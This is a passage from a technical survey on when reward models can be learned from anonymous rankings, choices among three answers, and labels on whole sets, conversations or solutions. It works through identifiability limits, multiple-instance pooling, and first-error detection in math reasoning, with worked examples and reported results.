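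| Population W | 20% of judges, who rank A first 20% of the time | 80% of judges, who rank A first 60% of the time | 52% | 29% | 19% |

Each ranking is as common in Population V as in Population W. A message that is no better than the other two would come first a third of the time. Both groups in Population V rank A first more often than that, so both like it, but a fifth of the judges in Population W dislike it. A developer who wants to avoid annoying a minority can't tell from these rankings whether a minority dislikes A.

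Counting unknowns explains the limit. In examples of this kind, k groups have 2k − 1 unknowns: k values for how much they like A, and k − 1 independent group shares. A ranking of 2k − 1 items shows only A's position, and the probabilities of the positions add up to 1, so the data supply 2k − 2 independent numbers, one fewer than the number of unknowns.

Zhao and colleagues apply this result to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four groups to votes over five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Recovering four groups in every case requires at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have found such a set, but argue that the interpretation needs a check for uniqueness.

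Finding groups of judges doesn't always require full rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* proves that two groups can be identified from ranked top twos together with pairwise comparisons, or from picks of the best answer in sets of two, three and four.

### Lengthening lists with generated answers

Li and colleagues tried to get around the limit by making short lists longer. One of their datasets, UltraFeedback, contains four answers to each prompt, ranked by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. They treated each criterion as a group of judges and used only prompts on which the rankings differed. Four groups would need at least eight answers, so they had a language model write more. They placed all the new answers below the original four without having anyone rank them.

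| Method | Rankings assigned to the right group | Pairs ordered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single-group method | – | 63.3% |
| Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 27% | 58–61% |
| MoPLEx without generated answers | – | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% |

Random guessing would assign about 25% of rankings to the right group, so the Bradley–Terry mixtures barely found the groups. On a second dataset, with 12 demographic profiles and only pairwise comparisons, MoPLEx assigned 57% of the labels to the right profile, compared with 18–20% for the Bradley–Terry mixtures.

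These are large improvements, but the generated answers can't have supplied the missing information about the groups. They come last for every judge, so their position doesn't help identify which group a judge belongs to. If we add a fourth message to the end of every ranking in Populations V and W, the two populations still produce identical data. Li and colleagues prove that adding answers can make the groups recoverable, but their proof covers data in which any answer can be ranked first, and the shortcut never ranks a generated answer first.

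The fitting procedure doesn't avoid this either. Lowering the generated answers' scores always improves the fit. As these scores fall, the generated answers drop out of the Plackett–Luce formula, leaving the original problem with four answers.

The generated answers raised accuracy by 4.3 points, perhaps because they gave the model extra examples of weak answers. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were only three runs, and accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of almost three points. MoPLEx beat every other method even without the generated answers, probably because each group applies the same criterion to hundreds of prompts. Zhao and colleagues' limit applies to a fixed list of items whose rewards can take any values, whereas a language model has to score all the prompts with one set of weights.

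Li and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that the original answers were likely to be better. When they scored the generated answers with models trained on each criterion, over 81% fell below the original answers and none reached the top two. They acknowledge the exceptions as a limitation, but these could be the most informative cases, because a group that liked some of the generated answers would stand out if its members could rank them.

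The simulations give better evidence that longer lists help, because the simulated judges ranked every answer. With three or four groups of judges, pairwise comparisons identified the groups no better than random guessing, while lists longer than twice the number of groups recovered them.

### Asking for a favorite of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study the case where a developer gets only one label from each judge. They assume that a judge's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as humor or length, with weights that vary from person to person. They aim to learn how these weights are distributed across the population.

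One comparison per judge isn't enough to tell noise from disagreement, even with infinitely many judges. Suppose half of them like humor and the other half dislike it equally strongly. If the first half picks the funnier message with probability p, the second half picks it with probability 1 − p, so every comparison splits 50–50 across all judges, whether they feel strongly or hardly care.

The result changes if each judge picks a favorite from three messages. Suppose the messages have humor scores of 1 (jokey), 0 (mixed) and −1 (serious). Judges who like humor give it a weight of 2, those who dislike it give it −2, and indifferent judges give it 0.

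| Judges | Jokey beats mixed | Mixed beats serious | Jokey beats serious | Mixed is the favorite of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% like humor, 50% dislike it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| All indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% like humor, 40% dislike it | 58% | 58% | 60% | 12% |
| 20% like humor, 80% indifferent | 58% | 58% | 60% | 29% |

Pairwise comparisons can't tell the first two populations apart, or the last two. Choices among three messages can, because judges with strong tastes in either direction rarely choose the mixed message.

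Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics which shows that having each judge pick one answer from a single set of three can identify the whole distribution of weights, without assuming a fixed number of groups. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in every feature, that judges' tastes do not affect which answers they see, and that very extreme tastes are rare enough. It also requires the features to be known in advance, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave the question of more general reward models open.

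*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which rewards vary randomly, following a normal distribution, and can be correlated between answers. For instance, people who like one joke may tend to like another. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify these correlations, but picks from three answers can. Comparing more answers in pairs doesn't help, because each pair supplies only one number, while the model has an unknown spread for each pair and an unknown average reward for each answer.

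Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once, from two or three phrases, and the method trained a separate language model for each group it found.

| Personality | Choices from two | Choices from three | Training with known groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of the opposites | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
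| Second of the opposites | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third personality | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

The figures are the share of test preferences that the best-matching model predicted correctly. Choices from three options improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it for the third. Part of the gain may arise because a pick from three carries more information than a pick from two. All the results are well below those from training with known groups, which also used more data.

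Another solution is to ask each judge for many comparisons. To recover one person's weights, the comparisons must differ in at least as many ways as there are features. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features.

### When anonymous comparisons are enough

Despite these impossibility results, anonymous comparisons can sometimes reveal two groups. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if two groups each follow a Bradley–Terry model and there are five or more items, unlimited comparisons of every pair determine both groups' rewards and shares in almost all cases. Here "almost all" means that rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of being an exception.

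At least five items are needed because, with fewer, there are more unknowns than equations. Two groups ranking n items have 2(n − 1) unknown reward gaps and one unknown share, and each pair of items gives one equation. Four items give 7 unknowns but only 6 equations, while five items give 9 unknowns and 10 equations. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check a case with five items and then extended the result to longer lists.

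This works because judges make mistakes. Suppose the judges in Populations X and Y follow the Plackett–Luce model, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from the top of each group's ranking to the bottom. In Population X, A beats C at odds of 4 to 1 in both groups, or 80% of the time. In Population Y, the odds are 8 to 1 in one group and 2 to 1 in the other, so A wins 78% of the time on average. Error-free judges would prefer A to C 100% of the time in both populations.

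A difference of two points is hard to detect. Even a developer who knew that X and Y were the only possibilities would need about 3,600 comparisons of pairs such as A and C to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error. If each judge compared both A with B and C with D, and the developer linked each judge's two answers, about 220 judges would be enough.

The table gives the conditions for each result, assuming unlimited data and judges who follow the stated model.

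| Label from each judge | Groups | Items | Can the groups be recovered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One comparison (Bradley–Terry) | 2 | 5 or more | In almost all cases |
| One favorite of three | 2 | 4 or more | In almost all cases |
| Full ranking (Plackett–Luce) | 2 | 4 or more | Always |
| Full ranking (Plackett–Luce) | k | 2k − 1 or fewer | Not always |
| Full ranking (Plackett–Luce) | Up to 2, 6 or 24 | 6, 8 or 10 | In almost all cases |

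The last two rows overlap. With ten items, Zhao and colleagues' limit rules out guaranteed recovery of six or more groups, but they also prove that up to 24 can be recovered in almost all cases. Recovery fails only when there is a coincidence, such as every judge finding all the items but one equally good.

The opposing groups that Chidambaram and colleagues describe are also a coincidence of this kind. If one group's tastes are the exact reverse of the other's, comparisons can't identify the two groups, even with a thousand items. A slight change in either group's tastes breaks the exact symmetry, but the developer may then need a huge amount of data to detect the difference. Chidambaram and colleagues also allow any distribution of tastes, so there is far more to learn than with two groups.

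Saravanan and colleagues analyze each question separately and assume nothing about the form of judges' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues can do better because they combine at least ten pairs and assume that each group follows the Bradley–Terry curve exactly. If that assumption is wrong, the fitted groups may not exist. For example, suppose all judges like humor but pay attention only 20% of the time and otherwise click at random. Their comparisons would match those of a population in which 60% like humor and 40% dislike it, so a two-group fit could produce a large group that dislikes humor even though no such judges exist. Asking each judge the same question twice would reveal the error. When comparing the jokey message with the serious one, judges from two real groups would contradict themselves about 4% of the time, and the distracted judges about 48% of the time.

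## Inferring members' rewards from one label on a set

When one label covers a whole set, the developer has to work out which members were responsible for it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. For example, customers of a travel company might rate a whole conversation with its chatbot rather than each reply. A developer might know that a program failed a long task but not which step caused the failure. Multiple-instance learning, which began with work on molecules and their shapes, studies what can be inferred from such labels.

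### The same labels under different pooling functions

Suppose a conversation that consists only of reply A gets a score of 2, and a conversation with replies A and B gets a score of 6. The reward of B then depends on the pooling function:

| Pooling function | Score of a set | Reward of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | The members' rewards added together | 4 |
| Average | The sum divided by the number of members | 10 |
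| Maximum | The reward of the best member | 6 |
| Minimum | The reward of the worst member | No value fits |
| One unknown member | The reward of a single member, which could be any of them | 6 |
| Learned weights | A weighted average, with weights fitted to the data | Any value above 6 |

The minimum fails because A would limit the second score to 2 or less. All the other functions fit both labels perfectly, so we can't tell from these labels which is right. Labels on sets with a different mix of members can narrow the choice. If a conversation contains A once and B twice, the sum predicts a score of 10, the average predicts 7.3 and the maximum predicts 6.

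Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri (2024), in *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression*, study the case in which one unknown member determines the label. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed having a neural network learn the weights, in the hope that the members responsible for a label would get high ones. *EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) connects the two ideas by explaining that picking a single member is the limit of a weighted average as the weights become more extreme. Learned weights make a model more flexible but add unknowns. In the example, B's reward is 7 if B gets 80% of the weight and 42 if it gets 10%.

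Many set labels are yes or no. If bad members count as 1 and good members as 0, taking the maximum means a set is bad if at least one member is bad. The average is the proportion of bad members. Researchers call the use of these proportions as labels "learning from label proportions".

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, stress that the two labels under the "at least one" rule are not interchangeable. If a judge correctly reports that none of four replies is bad, all four are good. If the judge reports that at least one is bad, 15 of the 16 possible combinations of good and bad replies remain. A report that exactly a quarter are bad leaves only four combinations.

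### Solving for rewards when scores add up

Suppose the chatbot opens a conversation either by asking for the booking number (A) or by apologizing (C). It closes either with a link to a refund form (B) or with a promise to call back (D). The rewards are A = 3, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 0, and customers score a conversation by the sum. The four possible conversations give four equations:

- A + B = 4
- B + C = 3
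- C + D = 2
- D + A = 3

Four equations would normally be enough for four unknowns, but one of these is redundant, because the first and third add up to A + B + C + D = 6, and so do the second and fourth. Adding any amount to both openings and subtracting it from both closings therefore leaves every score unchanged. For example, A = 4, B = 0, C = 3 and D = −1 fits the scores, and so does A = 2, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 1.

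In every solution, A is better than C by 1 and B is better than D by 1, so the best conversation is A followed by B. But the promise to call back could have a reward of −1, 0 or 1, so the scores don't show whether the chatbot would do better to leave it out.

Adding a score for {A, C} determines all four rewards. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − C = 1. If A and C together score 5, then A = 3 and C = 2, and the other equations give B = 1 and D = 0. In general, totals of pairs determine every reward if the pairs link all the members together and include a loop with an odd number of members, such as A–B–C–A. No ordinary conversation has two openings, so the developer would have to create one from A and C for a judge to score. A conversation with only one reply would also work.

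If every conversation has two replies, the scores also can't distinguish a fixed bonus, such as 2 points that every customer adds for politeness, from an extra point for each reply. Comparisons of equal-length segments have the same problem, and varying the length solves it in both cases.

Proportions give the same equations, but each member's value is known to be 0 or 1. If a judge reports how many bad replies each of the four original conversations contains, the counts identify every bad reply unless each conversation contains exactly one. In that case, the bad replies could be either the two openings or the two closings. If the judge reports only that each conversation contains at least one bad reply, seven combinations of good and bad replies remain possible.

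### Clearing harmless behaviors

Now suppose customers report only whether something in the conversation was unacceptable. The chatbot sometimes invents a discount, and it warns that fares may change in those conversations and no others. Only the discount is unacceptable, but the labels would be the same if only the warning were, or if both were. No amount of this data could show that the warning is acceptable, and a policy trained on the wrong explanation would stop warning customers.

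*Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) illustrates the problem with photographs. If spoons and forks appear only together, a program that learns from labels on whole photographs can't tell which object is the spoon. One photograph with a fork and no spoon would be enough to rule out the fork.

Doran and Ray turn this into a condition for learning the members' labels. For every harmless member, the chance that a set containing it is good must be at least some fixed amount above zero. Bad members appear only in bad sets, so unlimited data would then distinguish the two kinds of member. This suggests giving every member the label of its set, training an ordinary model on these labels, and ranking members by their predicted chance of a bad label. They report that tests on 55 datasets supported this method. An earlier positive result, by Blum and Kalai in 1998, required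 all members of all sets to be drawn independently from one distribution, which rules out most real sets.

Even when the condition holds, a developer may need a lot of data. If 95% of the conversations containing a harmless reply are bad for some other reason, the developer needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one good one. Mistakes by judges make this much harder. If customers overlook a bad reply 5% of the time, 95% of the conversations containing it also get a bad label, so the share of bad labels no longer distinguishes the two replies.

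### The gain and the limit for rare failures

Labeling sets can save effort when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are bad, independently of each other, and a developer groups them into sets at random. A set of n replies then contains at least one bad reply with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If none are bad, one label clears the whole set.

| Replies in the set | Chance that at least one is bad | Replies cleared per label, on average |
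| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 69 | 50% | 34.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 36.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 3.3 |

When 1% of replies are failures, sets of about 100 clear the most replies per label. Nearly all much larger sets contain a failure, so their labels provide little information, even about how common failures are. If the failure rate doubled to 2%, the share of sets containing a failure would rise from 63% to 87% with sets of 100, but only from 99.3% to almost 100% with sets of 500.

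When a set of 100 replies is labeled bad, the developer can find a bad reply with at most seven more labels by repeatedly splitting the set in half and asking about one half. Medical laboratories save tests in a similar way by pooling blood samples.

Labeling a set saves work only if it is easier than labeling each member. A judge who has to read 100 replies to find a bad one can mark which one it was with little extra effort. Set labels make more sense when the failure is visible but its cause is not, as when a program crashes after a hundred changes to its code. Most such sets are hard to split in half and retest, because later changes depend on earlier ones.

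Choosing the wrong pooling function is especially harmful here. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that averaging members' scores can let many good members hide a few bad ones. If good replies score 0 and bad ones score 1, one bad reply among 100 raises the average to only 0.01.

### Recovering step rewards from the total of a run

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats each run of a simulated agent as a set of steps. The label on a run is its total reward, and the model has to infer the reward of each step. A step's reward can depend on what happened earlier. In one task, the agent earns a reward for standing in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, and its current position doesn't show whether it has.

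They compared four neural networks on five tasks of this kind. Three of the networks update a memory at each step. The table gives the mean squared errors for the task with the key.

| Network | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory, adds up step rewards | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the total directly | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds up step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
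| Memory plus direct access to the current step, adds up step rewards | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network that predicts the total directly was the most accurate on totals, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network without memory. It never computes step rewards during training, so the researchers derived them afterwards from the change in the predicted total at each step. A developer who checked only the predicted totals would have chosen this network.

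Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, and the fourth network produced the best agents. In the hardest task, a spacecraft has to land, wait on the pad, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the fourth network reliably learned to hover. They did better than agents trained on the true rewards and hidden information, perhaps because the network's memory was easier to use.

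As in the earlier example of the robot in the hallway, reward can move from one step to another without changing any total, so the totals alone can't explain why the fourth network divided the reward correctly. Presumably, training favored the correct division because it was simpler.

All the labels came from a program that computed the exact total. To test the effect of errors, the researchers swapped labels between runs. They generally had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the fourth network did as badly as the network without memory did on perfect labels. People's errors may be less random than these swaps. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. Such ratings would follow a different pooling function, so a model that assumes a sum could give the final step credit for the whole run.

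### Finding the first wrong step from the final answer

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in ten steps may make its first mistake at any of them. Having people check every step takes much more work than checking the final answer, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses only labels on final answers.

Some earlier methods instead add up or average the steps' scores, which gives every step the same share of the blame. Others have a language model finish a partial solution many times and score the latest step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to estimate this chance of success from final answers and treats a large drop as a sign of an error. But a correct step can also lower the chance of success by starting a method that the model often gets wrong, and a wrong step may hardly affect it if the model usually corrects the mistake.

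*The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes that a solution is right if every step is right, and wrong if any step is wrong. This is the "at least one" rule, with errors as the bad members. Since errors carry into later steps, the paper labels each step together with all the steps before it. The members of a four-step solution are its first step, its first two steps, its first three steps and the whole solution. If the first error is in step 2, their correct labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1, where 1 marks a member that contains an error.

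The obvious pooling function, the maximum, failed in the paper's test on wrong solutions. The model predicted almost no chance of error at every step except the last, where the prediction jumped. The whole solution is itself one of the members, so a model that judges the final answer correctly can fit every label without learning anything about the earlier steps. For example, predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 have the same maximum as the members' correct labels.

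The paper replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which higher predictions get more weight. If pₜ is the predicted chance that the solution contains an error by step t, then:

set score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / (exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(pₙ/α))

The temperature α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The score approaches the maximum as α approaches zero, and the plain average as α grows. For a wrong solution, training pushes the score toward 1. The table compares three sets of predictions for the example.

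| Predictions for the four openings | Maximum | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| Error noticed only at the end: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.980 |
| Every step blamed: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted average rewards the model for detecting the error early, but it gives the highest score to predictions that also mark the correct first step as wrong. Only correct solutions discourage this, because they contain the same first step or a similar one, and marking it as wrong there raises the penalty.

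The paper's guarantee requires a limit on how much more often error-free openings appear in wrong solutions than in right ones. If that limit holds and α is small enough, the correct labels are the only predictions that minimize the average penalty with unlimited data. The limit is essentially Doran and Ray's condition. If at least 5% of the solutions containing each error-free opening are right, the ratio of wrong to right is at most 19. The condition fails on a problem that the language model never solves, because every opening then appears only in wrong solutions. For such a problem, the trained model would have to rely on similar openings from other problems.

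The guarantee applies to the best possible fit, which training may not reach. If the model can also adjust the weights, an early wrong guess about the faulty step can reinforce itself. The paper therefore treats the weights as fixed when computing each update, which raised the average score from 62.5 to 64.3 in one experiment.

### What the ProcessBench scores show

ProcessBench is a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score combines a model's accuracy at finding that step in wrong solutions with its accuracy at reporting no error in right ones. The paper uses the new method to train two language models and compares it with five other ways of learning from final answers.

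| Base model | New method | Best other method | New method, without the MATH part | Best other method, without the MATH part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 37.6 | 30.9 | 36.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

The researchers used the MATH part to choose α. They tried 20 values and kept the one that found the first wrong step most accurately on it, so this key setting relied on step-level labels. Three of the other methods also had a threshold chosen this way. Without the MATH part, the larger model's lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0, while the smaller model keeps most of its lead.

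The best α was 1 in this experiment, 0.2 with another base model and dataset, and 0.03 on a dataset that covers subjects such as law and physics. A developer who has only final answers would have no direct way to choose α. Performance also varied widely around the average scores. The larger model found the first error in 51% of wrong solutions to the easiest problems, but in only 11% of those to the hardest.

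The method did better when its assumption held exactly. In a separate test, the researchers took solutions in which people had marked the first error, labeled each solution wrong if it contained any error, and discarded the marks. A model trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on step-level labels. On the dataset with law and physics, it scored 46.0, while the step-level model scored 49.5.

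Final answers are a less reliable guide, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, so the weakest-link rule implies that crossing out the sixes was a valid step. When the researchers replaced 20% of the right solutions with flawed ones still labeled right, the average score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring about occasional lucky answers, but less so about a flaw that never affects the answer, such as a false justification for a correct formula. With labels based on final answers, that step would always be labeled right.

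### Why totals can be enough to train a policy

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a language model's mathematical solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the improvement from these step labels over labels on final answers as about 8%. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether step labels have an inherent advantage for training a policy.

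If the label on a run is the sum of its steps' rewards, a developer can fit step rewards to these totals and use them to estimate the average total reward of a new policy. Apart from a term for how many reward functions the developer considers, the error is at most proportional to H^1.5 × √(C/n), where H is the number of steps, n is the number of labeled runs, and C measures how poorly those runs cover the new policy's steps. If the new policy takes some step ten times as often as the policy that produced the data, C is at least 10. For a given error and C, the number of labeled runs needed grows at most in proportion to H^3.

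Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's total reward, not the error in each step's reward, so their result is consistent with the earlier example, in which totals failed to determine the rewards. In the four conversations, the unknown amount that can move between openings and closings cancels out whenever a conversation has one of each, so it can't affect a developer's choice among such conversations. The proof extends this idea to longer runs. When many runs pass through the same state, any error in the rewards before that state must be nearly constant across those runs, and errors in the rewards after it must cancel it out, because otherwise some of the totals would be wrong.

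The argument applies only when different runs pass through the same states, and runs of a language model usually don't. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the data come from choosing at random. If both options at each step lead to the same state, a policy that always makes the same choices takes each of its steps only twice as often as they occur in the data. A language model's state, however, includes all the text so far. A particular text of 20 such choices appears once in about a million random runs, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole runs.

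Jia and colleagues also study developers' practice of scoring a step by letting a policy finish the task from there. Using the policy's chance of success directly as the step's reward can favor the wrong choice. Suppose method X always works if the next step is right, but the policy gets that step right only half the time. Method Y works 80% of the time whatever happens next. The best plan is X followed by the right step. If each step is rewarded with its chance of success, that plan gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while Y gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Scoring each step by its advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected result, fixes this. If the policy picks X and Y equally often, its chance of success at the start is 0.65. The plan with X then gets −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35, and Y gets 0.15 + 0 = 0.15. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage under any policy as the reward leads to the best plan.

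*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers programs that collect their own data as they learn. With good coverage, totals are again almost as useful as step labels. But the paper constructs two-step tasks in which a program that receives only totals needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward. With step rewards, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Fitting a reward to the totals first and exploring afterwards can also fail, because the program may get stuck where new runs add no information. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the reward and the expected future results together.

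None of these guarantees helps locate a wrong step in a solution. A developer can always write a right-or-wrong label as a sum of step rewards by giving the last step all the reward. This would be enough to compare policies, but it doesn't show which step was wrong. The model with maximum pooling learned the same assignment of rewards.

### Whether models learn the right member labels

Even when the data determine the members' labels, a model may learn something else. Raff and Holt built a test for this using artificial sets that follow the "at least one" rule. During training, every good set also contains an easily recognized, harmless marker that should have no effect, but a model can fit the labels by treating the marker's absence as a sign of a bad set. At test time, the marker appears only in bad sets. For the travel chatbot, this would be like training on good conversations that all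 end with "Have a nice trip", along with bad ones that don't, then testing on bad conversations that do.

Each neural network's score was how often it ranked a random bad set above a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Four popular networks scored 100% in training and 0% in the test, meaning they ranked every test pair the wrong way round. A fifth popular network never learned the training data. Two less popular networks scored 100% in the test. One of them, mi-Net, scores each member separately and gives the set its highest member score, so adding a harmless member can never lower a set's score.

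Maximum pooling therefore passed this test but failed on mathematical reasoning. The members of Raff and Holt's sets are separate objects, while each opening of a solution contains all the earlier ones. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is correct. A method that deliberately ignores the "at least one" rule also passed, and mi-Net failed a second test in which a set counts as bad only if it contains two particular kinds of member.

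In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) offer a theoretical explanation. They conclude that a network can't be relied on to learn members' labels if it mixes the members' features before scoring them, or multiplies a member's features by a weight that depends on the whole set. Information about the other members then leaks into each member's score. Averaging separately computed scores works if the members are independent. Of the five designs they examine, only conjunctive pooling works more generally. It scores each member on its own features and then applies learned weights to the scores.

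This result assumes that the lowest achievable error on sets is a weighted sum of the lowest achievable errors on members. That assumption can't hold for every dataset, because no pooling function could distinguish the fork from the spoon if they always appeared together. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, conjunctive pooling was also less accurate at finding wrong steps than the temperature-weighted average, even though the solutions' labels followed the "at least one" rule exactly.

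## Labeling a set for how its members work together

The set labels discussed so far describe the members themselves, such as that one of them is bad or that their rewards add up to 6. Other set labels describe how the members work together. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for two things to do with a child on a rainy afternoon. Answer A suggests building a fort out of blankets, A′ suggests building a den out of sofa cushions, and C suggests baking bread. Their individual rewards are 0.9 for A, 0.88 for A′ and 0.7 for C. The parent would still prefer {A, C} to {A, A′}, because A′ adds little to A.

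The table lists four qualities that belong to a set. In each example, every member could pass if a judge saw it alone.

| Quality | Question for the judge | A set that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety | Do the answers differ? | Two ways to build a fort |
| Coverage | Does the set include everything it should? | Five accurate answers that all explain the same cause of a war |
| Mutual consistency | Can all the answers be right together? | A 70% chance of rain and a 45% chance of no rain |
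| Matching a distribution | Do the answers appear in the right proportions? | Ten answers that all give the view of 70% of the public |

### Why rewards for single answers fall short

Adding up the members' rewards gives 1.78 for {A, A′} and 1.60 for {A, C}, which ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose the parent's actual value for a set is this sum, minus 0.5 if the two answers are near-copies. Then {A, A′} is worth 1.28, {A, C} 1.60 and {A′, C} 1.58.

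A developer who had only these three scores might not notice a problem, because rewards of 0.65 for A, 0.63 for A′ and 0.95 for C add up to all three scores exactly. However, these rewards rank C highest, although it is the worst of the three on its own, so a chatbot trained on them to give one suggestion would tell everyone to bake bread.

Labels on single answers would expose the mistake. So would a fourth answer, C′, which suggests baking rolls and is worth 0.68 alone. {A′, C′} is then worth 1.56, while {C, C′} is worth only 0.88. Now two of the parent's preferences conflict under any reward for single answers:

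- Preferring {A, C} to {A, A′} requires C to have a higher reward than A′.
- Preferring {A′, C′} to {C, C′} requires A′ to have a higher reward than C.

The conflict arises with any pooling function in which raising one member's reward never lowers the set's score. These functions include the sum, average, maximum and minimum.

Adding up a reward for each answer also fails to capture how well a set matches a distribution of opinions, though for a slightly different reason. If 70% of people would answer yes to a question, a representative set of ten answers has seven yeses and three noes. No choice of rewards for yes and no gives that mix a higher total than every other mix. If one answer has a higher reward, the set with the highest total contains only that answer. If the rewards are equal, every mix has the same total.

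### Testing whether a set's value is a sum

A set's value is a sum of member values exactly when each member adds the same amount to every set it joins (counting the empty set as 0). In the example, A′ adds 0.88 to {C} but only 0.38 to {A}, so the value isn't a sum. A developer who has scores only for pairs can instead split the same four answers into pairs in two ways and compare the totals, which would be equal if the values were sums. Here, {A, C} and {A′, C′} total 3.16, while {A, A′} and {C, C′} total 2.16.

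Asking only whether each answer improves the set can miss how its members work together, because A′ improves both {A} and {C} but by different amounts. The economics survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) calls a ranking separable if the rest of the set never affects whether adding an object helps or hurts. It gives an example of a separable ranking that no sum of the objects' individual values can reproduce.

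When judges only compare sets, no sum fits their judgments if some list of those judgments has every member appearing equally often on the winning and losing sides. A sum would give both sides the same total, but the winning side must have the higher one. The two conflicting preferences above form such a list, since A, A′, C and C′ each appear once on each side. If no such list can be drawn from a ranking of all the sets, even with repeated judgments and some ties, then some sum fits.

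A simpler test asks whether adding the same objects to two sets ever changes which is better. Barberà and colleagues report that this test is sufficient with up to four objects but not with five, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959. A ranking can pass the simpler test and still contain these four judgments:

- {2, 3, 5} beats {1, 4}
- {1, 5} beats {2, 3}
- {3, 4} beats {2, 5}
- {2} beats {3, 5}

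Objects 2, 3 and 5 appear twice on each side, and objects 1 and 4 appear once, so no sum can reproduce all four.

### What the user will do with the set

Judges can't compare sets sensibly without knowing how someone will use them. Even if everyone agrees that A is better than C, the ranking of {A}, {C} and {A, C} depends on that use, as the survey's examples show.

| Use of the set | Example | Ranking |
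| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance picks one member | The chatbot shows one of the answers at random | {A}, then {A, C}, then {C} |
| The user picks one member now | The parent reads both ideas and follows the better one | {A} and {A, C} tie, then {C} |
| The user picks one member later and may change their mind | The parent saves the list for next week | {A, C}, then {A}, then {C} |
| The user gets every member, and all are good | The family builds a fort and then bakes | {A, C}, then {A}, then {C} |

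Two judges who agree on every answer could still give a set opposite labels if they imagine different uses for it, so the instructions have to include the intended use.

The third row shows how variety can be useful even to people who don't value it for its own sake. Suppose half of all children prefer building and half prefer baking:

| | A | A′ | C | Best of {A, A′} | Best of {A, C} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
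| Children who prefer building | 1 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Children who prefer baking | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

The averages for single answers are the same as before, but {A, C} now wins even without a penalty for near-copies. To explain this preference, we need two rewards for each answer, one for each kind of child.

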